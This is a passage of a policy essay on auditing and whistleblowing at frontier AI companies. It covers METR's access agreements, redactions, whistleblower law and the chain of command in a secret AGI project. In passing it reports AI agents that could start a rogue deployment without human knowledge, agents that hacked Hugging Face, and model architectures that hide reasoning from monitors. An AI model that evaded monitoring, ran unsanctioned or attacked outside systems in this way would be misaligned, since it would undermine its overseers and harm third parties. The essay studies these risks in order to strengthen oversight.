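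METR's separate published reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report partly make up for this. Anthropic revised the report after hearing METR's criticisms, and METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it.

### A joint report on four companies

METR wrote its own assessment in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made one that was very hard to shut down.

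METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information could be published. The companies saw a draft of the final public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

The companies still kept a good deal of power. Each could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved any of its information for publication, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a while and left because it didn't like the pilot's direction. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions.

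METR said openly that it had agreed to this because it depends on good relations with the companies. This affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Most editors would cut such claims anyway, but METR also said explicitly that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", so the pilot shouldn't be treated as providing it.

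### An office inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that in private talks, as late as 5 October, both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

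On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

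News reports disagree about what METR can see. Reuters wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture would stay off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, listed the same material as things Anthropic could redact from METR's publications, and so did UA.News. If METR can see the architecture but must keep it confidential, it can still take it into account. If METR can't see the architecture, Anthropic has kept a core secret from six people who could leak it, but METR has to take the company's word on any question that depends on it.

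METR is a special case even at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic says newcomers need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. This is reasonable, but it also means that evaluators need a good relationship with Anthropic before they can publish criticism of it without its permission.

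Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell, who works for the security company Suzu Labs, criticized it for a different reason in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get teams of examiners, while six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time keeping up. He would still rather have the six than not.

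His complaint complicates the leak example. Adding six auditors adds little risk of a leak, but six may be too few to do the job. With 60 auditors, under the same assumptions, the yearly chance of a leak would be 22.9%.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's closest study of a company's research came out on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI, in a project that began separately from the October arrangement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

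METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this. It also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months and found no significant ones.

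Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that this included the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In a summary that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

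Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

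This is essentially Yudkowsky's argument for closure, and it is a good one if the evidence really would help rivals. But a company about to go public would also want to believe it for commercial reasons. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each influenced the decision.

In March, METR thought the redacted passages had made little difference to its conclusions. In November they were central, because a question about how fast a company can improve its AI is very close to a question about how it does so. Keeping research closed may therefore conflict with auditing much more when the auditor asks what is coming next than when the auditor asks whether today's model is dangerous. Two cases don't prove a trend, but a project trying to build AGI would give people even more reason to ask what is coming next.

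### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the resources on offer as saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. But each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs, and OpenAI has to agree on the scope first.

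Zvi Mowshowitz described the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

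OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. More unusually, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The interview rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether the public hears the details when an employee reports a problem that left no record.

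Critics said this wasn't what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves individual team members and chooses which staff they meet. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz added that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He was still glad the assessment was happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

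An earlier investigation suggests why the limits matter. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. The work was supposed to take two days. Reuters reported that it took six, over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. An auditor whose contract ended on the second day would have had to report from incomplete records.

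### Who controls the audit

The table compares the arrangements. In every one of them the company decided whether to let the auditor in.

| Arrangement | Who chose the auditor | What the company could remove or delay | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Passages in its own report; METR assessed the redactions | With each review |
| Four-company report, February to March | METR ran it and companies opted in | Any non-public information about itself, but no approval of the final text | A company could leave silently before approving its information |
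| METR's study of research speed, August to October | Anthropic | Any non-public information; METR could say that it had done so | After an agreed study |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Presumably if either side withdraws |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | OpenAI | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request delays | After a fixed term, unless OpenAI agrees to more |

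METR had the deepest access for its study of research speed, seeing unprecedented amounts of data, but Anthropic's right to redact was broader there than the one it announced for the METR team in October. As written, the October terms are the best in the table. A fair test of them would be a report that Anthropic dislikes and that depends on secrets outside the narrow categories.

At least with METR, the companies' influence comes mainly from their control over access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although companies do give it access and free use of their models. It could replace a donor who left, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic. METR and Redwood acknowledged this kind of pressure after the Hugging Face investigation. They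 stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms so that companies can't pick the most obliging evaluator. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It includes independent evaluation but, as Reuters noted, doesn't specify how it should work.

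In Bovens's terms, these auditors provide information and some judgement. They can't impose consequences beyond bad publicity, and the company can decline to have them back. A law that appointed the auditors and set their access would remove much of that weakness, though someone would still need the power to act on their findings.

### Trusting an auditor who has seen more

Because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence in November, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, as METR said. The public gets something closer to expert testimony than to a scientific result. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, but they can still ask whether METR is competent and whether it would have spoken up if the facts had been different.

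There is some evidence that METR would. It said that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which can't have been welcome shortly before a stock market flotation. METR also told people something they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Mowshowitz observed that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed much apart from one jump. The acceleration was clear once METR added the unreleased models.

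Outsiders could also use the finding to hold Anthropic to its own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its status under that policy. So a heavily redacted audit can still be useful if it includes a conclusion that people can compare with a public promise.

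A clean report is harder to interpret. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious problem, and that an auditor would find and publish 80% of such problems without raising false alarms. After a clean report, the reader should put the chance of a problem at about 5%. If short visits, redactions and the fear of losing access cut the 80% to 40%, a clean report should lower the chance only to about 13%. The reader therefore needs to know the terms of the audit as well as its result, so METR's statements about its redactions are useful even when METR can't disclose what is missing.

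Even an honest and competent auditor can misread the evidence. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Technical methods that let a company prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it might eventually reduce the need for trust, but they wouldn't settle disagreements about what the evidence means.

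A second team could help with that, because the public could see whether two groups that had read the same secrets came to the same view. In the leak example, another six auditors would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 18.6% to 19.1%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tried this. METR was the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier when the company announced the tier, and OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different job, so none will check another's work.

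## Restricted knowledge and whistleblowing

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it. A closed project depends on whistleblowers more than an open one does, because hardly anyone else could notice the problem. Auditors can examine only what a company shows them or what somebody tells them to look for, but employees may already know where the problem is.

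For a warning to have any effect, somebody must know the facts, recognise that something is wrong, and be able to report it without losing their job, savings or liberty. The recipient must also be able to act. Even a perfect law against retaliation would not help in a project where nobody knew enough to complain.

### How a closed project weakens each link

Silos make it harder for potential whistleblowers to notice wrongdoing. An engineer who trains the model may never see its safety tests, and the person who runs the tests may never hear what the director told the board about them. In that case, neither would know if the director had lied.

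Replacing staff with AI has a similar effect. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo writes that a company with AGI could do its research with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed. His examples of earlier projects are Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, and Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Google gave up both after its employees found out and protested.

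Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can see a serious wrong has a 2% chance of reporting it to an outsider, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report is 98%. With 20 it is 33%, and with five it is 10%. The same calculation applies to leaks, so a project that shrinks its silo to protect its secrets also loses most of its potential whistleblowers.

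An AI that replaces a researcher could in principle also report wrongdoing. But the project's leaders would decide whether to allow this, and the wrongdoing it reported could be their own. Kokotajlo also expects the company's security team to want the AI's help identifying employees who might be leaking information.

Security screening makes a project's staff less likely to recognize misconduct. At Yudkowsky's "adequate" levels, everyone has passed something like a government clearance and agrees with the secrecy policy. People who doubt the policy don't get in, or they hide their doubts, and those inside can discuss the project only with one another. They might be very good at spotting a flaw in the AI, especially if the project has the alignment mindset, and still see nothing wrong when their leaders use secrecy to cover up misconduct.

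Confidentiality agreements weaken whistleblowing, because an employee who reports a danger may have to persuade a court that the agreement didn't forbid the report. Small silos weaken it further, because if only four people saw a test result, an anonymous complaint about it has few possible sources.

Whoever receives a whistleblower's complaint can also fail to act on it. If the project's leaders have already brought the president in, as Kokotajlo expects, the president will treat anyone who complains as a traitor. Kokotajlo adds that the White House could help suppress or discredit the complaint, and that probably no other part of the government could close the project without the president's approval.

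This is a prediction, and it is weaker for a project that outlasts an election, since a new president has no earlier decision to defend. But if it is right, better legal protection wouldn't solve the whistleblower's problem, because they have already reached the most powerful official in the country and that official opposes them.

### The case for a narrow channel

A defender of the six criteria can accept all this and still not want employees to decide for themselves what to publish. If Yudkowsky is right about leaks, an engineer who sends the training code to a newspaper to prove her complaint could cause the disaster she was trying to prevent, even if she is right about the danger.

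The more people who can publish restricted information, the more the decision to publish depends on whoever is most alarmed. If each of 200 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that only publication could save the world, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. A spy could also pose as a worried employee. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a US government AGI project and acknowledges that somebody might sabotage it under the guise of a safety concern.

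The argument is strong for technical secrets but weak for almost everything else. For example, a rival learns nothing useful from hearing that a director skipped the safety tests or lied to the board.

Defenders can also reply that screening doesn't have to select for obedience. A project could ask candidates whether they had ever reported a superior, and prefer those who had. Yudkowsky's criterion of common good commitment suggests a similar preference. In the example above, five people would each need a chance of about 8% of reporting a wrong to match 20 people at 2%, so a small group with unusually strong consciences could make up for its size. But the leaders appoint the screeners. Leaders who planned to abuse their power would screen for obedience instead, and outsiders couldn't easily tell.

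### The Szilárd petition

The Manhattan Project shows what can happen to dissent that stays inside a secret project. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilárd, who had helped to start the American bomb programme, wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed the final version. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller consulted the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, and declined to circulate it.

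Szilárd sent the petition up through the project's hierarchy. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, passed it to the army on 24 July. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and had long distrusted Szilárd, held it until 1 August, then sent it to the office of the Secretary of War. The order to use the bomb had gone out on 25 July. Truman was in Europe for the Potsdam conference and apparently never saw the petition.

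Truman would probably have used the bomb anyway. But the petitioners had the knowledge and were willing to use the approved channel, which failed because one of the people whose plans they opposed controlled how fast their message travelled. They also had no safe alternative, because showing the petition to Congress or a newspaper would have revealed that the bomb existed, even though the petition contained a moral argument and hardly any physics.

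### OpenAI's exit agreements

Szilárd complained about a lawful decision, and AI employees have faced the same difficulty. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, but the law gave him little protection.

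Unlike a promise to keep secrets, a promise of this kind forbids criticism even when it reveals no secrets. Yudkowsky's idea of closure doesn't require such terms, and a project could drop them without becoming less secure. They may still be very effective, because most people would find $2 million hard to give up. The public doesn't learn what the people who sign would have said.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of these dangers involved none. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.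 They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. A defender of closure could agree to something fairly close to this.

### What the law protects in late 2026

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, partly addresses the letter. Its whistleblower clause bans contracts that would stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who complained every month, and show the complaints to their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed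 them anyway.

The law also requires companies to publish safety rules, which gives employees more to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, describes this as the law's main success. A company now breaks the law if it violates its published rules or makes misleading statements about them, and any employee can report that.

Dangers that break no law are harder to report. The protection for reporting them covers only employees responsible for dealing with "critical safety incidents", and courts may have to decide who they are. It leaves out contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody can reliably calculate the casualties or damage from a new kind of risk, so a cautious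 employee may decide to keep quiet.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the law for lacking a proper set of remedies. This is too harsh, since courts can grant injunctions and award legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The table compares SB 53 with the main federal proposal and with EU law.

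| Law | Status | Who can report | Dangers that break no other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees | Only catastrophic risks, and only for certain employees |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a specific danger |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Protection since 2 August 2026 | People with a professional connection to the company, including contractors | Only if they infringe the AI Act |

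The federal bill would fill several of California's gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress might also weaken California's existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that another pending package would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones, according to the office of one of its sponsors. If the package eliminated SB 53's publication duties, employees would have fewer violations to report, even if the whistleblower clause survived.

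Europe's advantage is that insiders can report to a regulator with clearer powers to act. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established that such risks are its responsibility. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, and companies face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Insiders can write to the Office through an encrypted inbox and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

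However, the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office promises to tell whistleblowers within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Kokotajlo thinks companies keep a new capability secret for about that long, so the answer could easily come after the decision that worried the employee. EU law probably also couldn't stop an American company from dismissing someone in California for using the inbox.

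These whistleblower protections are weakest for a government-run project. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the AI Act doesn't cover systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes. A government project with military-grade security would therefore fall largely outside both laws.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. All three had raised concerns inside the company about new model architectures that might make an AI's reasoning harder for people to monitor.

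A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and the investigators named him as the suspected leaker. He denies being the leaker.

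OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but doesn't say what it was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

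The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt and had first removed the company's secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

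Outsiders can't tell who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of OpenAI because of its record, but accepted that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, its silence leaves remaining staff unsure what they must avoid doing. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but the fear would be a reasonable response to OpenAI's public statements.

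SB 53 might not have helped them. The clause doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who reported a concern about catastrophic risk to one would have no clear protection under it.

Another OpenAI episode is closer to ordinary whistleblowing. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to ask Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Citing the New York Times, their letter said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If this is accurate, the employees knew the facts, recognized the danger and reported it to executives, who put the release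 schedule first.

### Letting warnings out while keeping secrets in

Groves could hold back a petition, and OpenAI's executives could answer a warning with a remark about deadlines, because nothing obliged them to resolve the disagreement. To address this, Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government AGI project distinguishes a channel for reporting dissent, which mainly makes leaders aware of it, from a channel for resolving it, which must work towards an agreed answer.

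Her model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the case to a panel of three. The members should have technical expertise and ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AGI project, internal auditors could serve on the panel. A surrogate could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. An employee who thought the panel had misunderstood the concern could appeal, and the whole process could be limited to people with clearances.

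Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run immediately if they suspect extreme and imminent danger, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The run would stop before anyone had decided whether to believe the warning. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. A saboteur could misuse this power, but if a halt needed senior approval to last more than an hour, each attempt would use up about 0.01% of a one-year lead. In her more cautious version, technical staff could only request a halt, and compliance or risk staff would have to review the request quickly.

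These measures would have helped the two OpenAI employees more than they would help anyone in Kokotajlo's scenario, because an internal panel can overrule a manager but is unlikely to overrule a president and a board who agree. Employees also risk retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that most agencies forbid retaliation against people who use existing dissent channels, but that it has occasionally happened, and that nobody has yet tested whether US whistleblower law covers such channels. She suggests that Congress should name them explicitly, and that employees should need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

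Employees need to be able to take complaints about the leadership to someone outside it. A project could clear a few such people in advance and let every employee approach them without permission. If these recipients had the power to demand documents, a whistleblower would only have to tell them which file to ask for and would not have to remove any secret material. Different institutions could appoint the recipients, so that a president who was party to the project would control at most one of them. The recipients would add slightly to the risk of a leak, as auditors do. They would also need the power to stop the work, which Yudkowsky's criterion of trustworthy command makes the hardest power to grant.

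The remaining gap is what employees may say in public. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Kokotajlo would go further and encourage employees to post unvetted criticisms of the company's safety case. A stricter project could still list subjects staff may always discuss publicly, such as whether it ran the tests it promised. It could also let them announce that a complaint had passed its deadline unanswered, without describing the complaint. A rival would learn almost nothing from this, but it would work only if the public already knew the project existed.

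No such list would cover the warning that mattered most to Korbak and Balesni. They feared that new architectures would hide an AI's reasoning, and the architecture is what a company most wants to protect. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has the same problem, since its employees are not supposed to share model architectures with METR, according to the Hindustan Times. An employee could say publicly that a new model is harder to monitor, but couldn't prove it without explaining why. Only a cleared recipient allowed to see the design could check such a warning.

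## A tight chain of command and democratic control

A cleared outsider who confirms a whistleblower's warning still needs somebody with the power to act on it. In a democracy, that power normally belongs to elected officials or to someone they appoint and can remove. Yudkowsky's adequate project gives it to a small group of technical leaders, under a board that shares their view of the danger. In some remarks he goes further and rejects particular kinds of political control outright.

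### Erasing the AI to stop its release

In an adequate project, the technical leaders have a way to erase the disks in case the board "suddenly decides to try to open-source the AI anyway", and the board accepts this. Yudkowsky doesn't spell out his reasoning, but it follows from his leak scenario. A project that erases its AI by mistake loses a lot of work but can start again, whereas it can't get the copies back after publishing by mistake, and in his scenario everybody dies. So it makes sense to let the people most likely to notice that publishing is a mistake prevent it, even against their superiors' wishes.

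On this reading, the clause is less alarming than it sounds. Deleting files can't be used to conquer a country, and the power to stop something is usually safer than the power to do it. The board also consents in advance, much as a country can adopt a constitution that bars its parliament from passing certain laws.

But Yudkowsky also requires every board member to understand the danger fully, and such a board would be unlikely to vote to publish the AI. The clause protects the project if the board is badly chosen. He offers no similar protection against badly chosen technical leaders, who could use the same equipment to threaten to erase the AI if the board tried to dismiss them, or to erase it when investigators arrived. Rebuilding the AI would also take time. If it took a year, a project with a two-year lead would lose half of that lead, and one with a six-month lead would lose the race.

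A project could easily address some of this. It could require a second person, who doesn't report to the technical lead, to approve any erasure. It could also keep its minutes, orders and safety results where the technical leaders can't reach them, so that the evidence would survive if the AI were erased. It couldn't safely keep the full training records there, because a board determined to publish the AI could use them to rebuild it.

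### Answering to heads of state

Yudkowsky objected to putting Trump, Putin or the United Nations Security Council in charge of an AGI project because the first AGI's operators would have what he called a "single effective veto point" over every other powerful use of AI. Everyone else would need the operators' permission to enhance human intelligence, for example, or to build a better AGI. If the operators took orders from a head of state, that one person could refuse permission forever.

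This is a good reason to care who is in command, but it applies to anyone who might hold that position. An unelected technical director would have the same veto, with no fixed term and no opposition party. Yudkowsky also names individuals, but the important differences are between the offices they hold. Trump had to face an election in 2020 and lost it, while Putin had little to fear from his own elections. A better test would be whether the chain of command would stay safe under the worst person likely to lead it, including the worst likely technical director.

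A different problem with the Security Council is that any of its five permanent members, including Russia, can block a decision. This might suit a project whose main danger is doing too much, but in Yudkowsky's scenario a deadlock could be fatal because the project must act before a careless rival does. He doesn't say whether the risk of deadlock was his reason.

A project also has to be somewhere, and the government of that place can send in the police or cut off the electricity. So the project can refuse to answer to its government only while the government doesn't know about it or chooses to leave it alone.

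### Voters who don't exist yet

Yudkowsky imagines a universe in which 99.9% of sapient beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth long ago "decided or voted" that emulations (software copies of human minds) weren't real people. He thinks this could be much worse than a universe of paperclips. He therefore considers any argument from democratic legitimacy self-defeating if it ends with almost all sapient beings unable to vote.

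The reasoning seems to be that a democratic decision has authority because the people who must live with it had a say in making it. If a decision permanently denied future minds the vote, almost everyone living under it would be a future mind who had no say in it. The principle that seemed to support the decision would then imply that it lacks authority.

This argument works against one kind of democratic decision. Most democrats already accept, similarly, that a parliament couldn't justify abolishing elections by pointing to its majority. But the argument doesn't support an unelected command, because neither future minds nor anyone alive today would have voted for the technical leaders. If a lack of votes makes a decision illegitimate, the project's decisions are less legitimate than the electorate's.

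Simply giving every future mind a vote wouldn't solve the problem either, because someone who could copy themselves a million times could win almost any election. A society with emulations would need new rules about who counts as a separate voter, though nobody has to settle them before building AGI. The argument is best read as a limit on the irreversible decisions that anyone, elected or not, may make for others.

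### Judging the command from outside

Yudkowsky could reply that voters would choose worse commanders than people who understand alignment would, because people without an alignment mindset can't recognise it in others. A senator choosing the head of an AGI project would have this problem.

Past results and examinations set by other surgeons let people choose a surgeon without being able to operate, but similar checks don't help much in judging an AGI project. Nobody has aligned an AGI before, and the experts disagree about what an examination should cover. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts tended to be more worried, so whoever chose the examiners would largely determine who passed.

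Outsiders can judge leaders' honesty more easily than their technical insight. They can check whether the leaders kept earlier promises and whether they would profit from releasing the AI, and they can ask former colleagues. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI (Harris and Harris, 2025), cites a researcher at an AI company who described one unnamed chief executive as power-hungry and a liar. This surprised Harris and Harris enough that they interviewed several other people who had dealt with him, and most broadly agreed.

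Evidence of this kind can disqualify a candidate for command but can hardly establish that one is fit. The sensible response is to make a bad choice easier to correct, with fixed terms and a way to dismiss people. Such limits are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's requirement that the technical lead have effectively unlimited political capital.

### Secrets that need the public's consent

Political theorists were working on a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AGI. The usual starting point is *Democratic Secrecy*, a 1999 essay by Dennis Thompson of Harvard. Thompson's dilemma, as quoted in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen 2009), is that citizens can't evaluate some policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". For example, a government can't publicly debate where to station its spies, but citizens can't hold it to account for a policy they know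 nothing about.

Thompson thought democratic values could support secrecy as well as openness. If citizens would approve of a policy that works only in secret, publishing it stops them from getting what they want. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, describes his remedy as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public openly decides what kinds of things the government may keep secret, without learning the particular secrets.

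Thompson and Amy Gutmann made this into a test. A policy's details may be secret, but the policy itself and the fact that some details are secret must be public. Citizens must be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards. An AGI project could pass most of this test without weakening its closure. A public law could disclose the project's existence and purpose, who commands it, and which kinds of information it may withhold, while the weights, code and key ideas remained secret.

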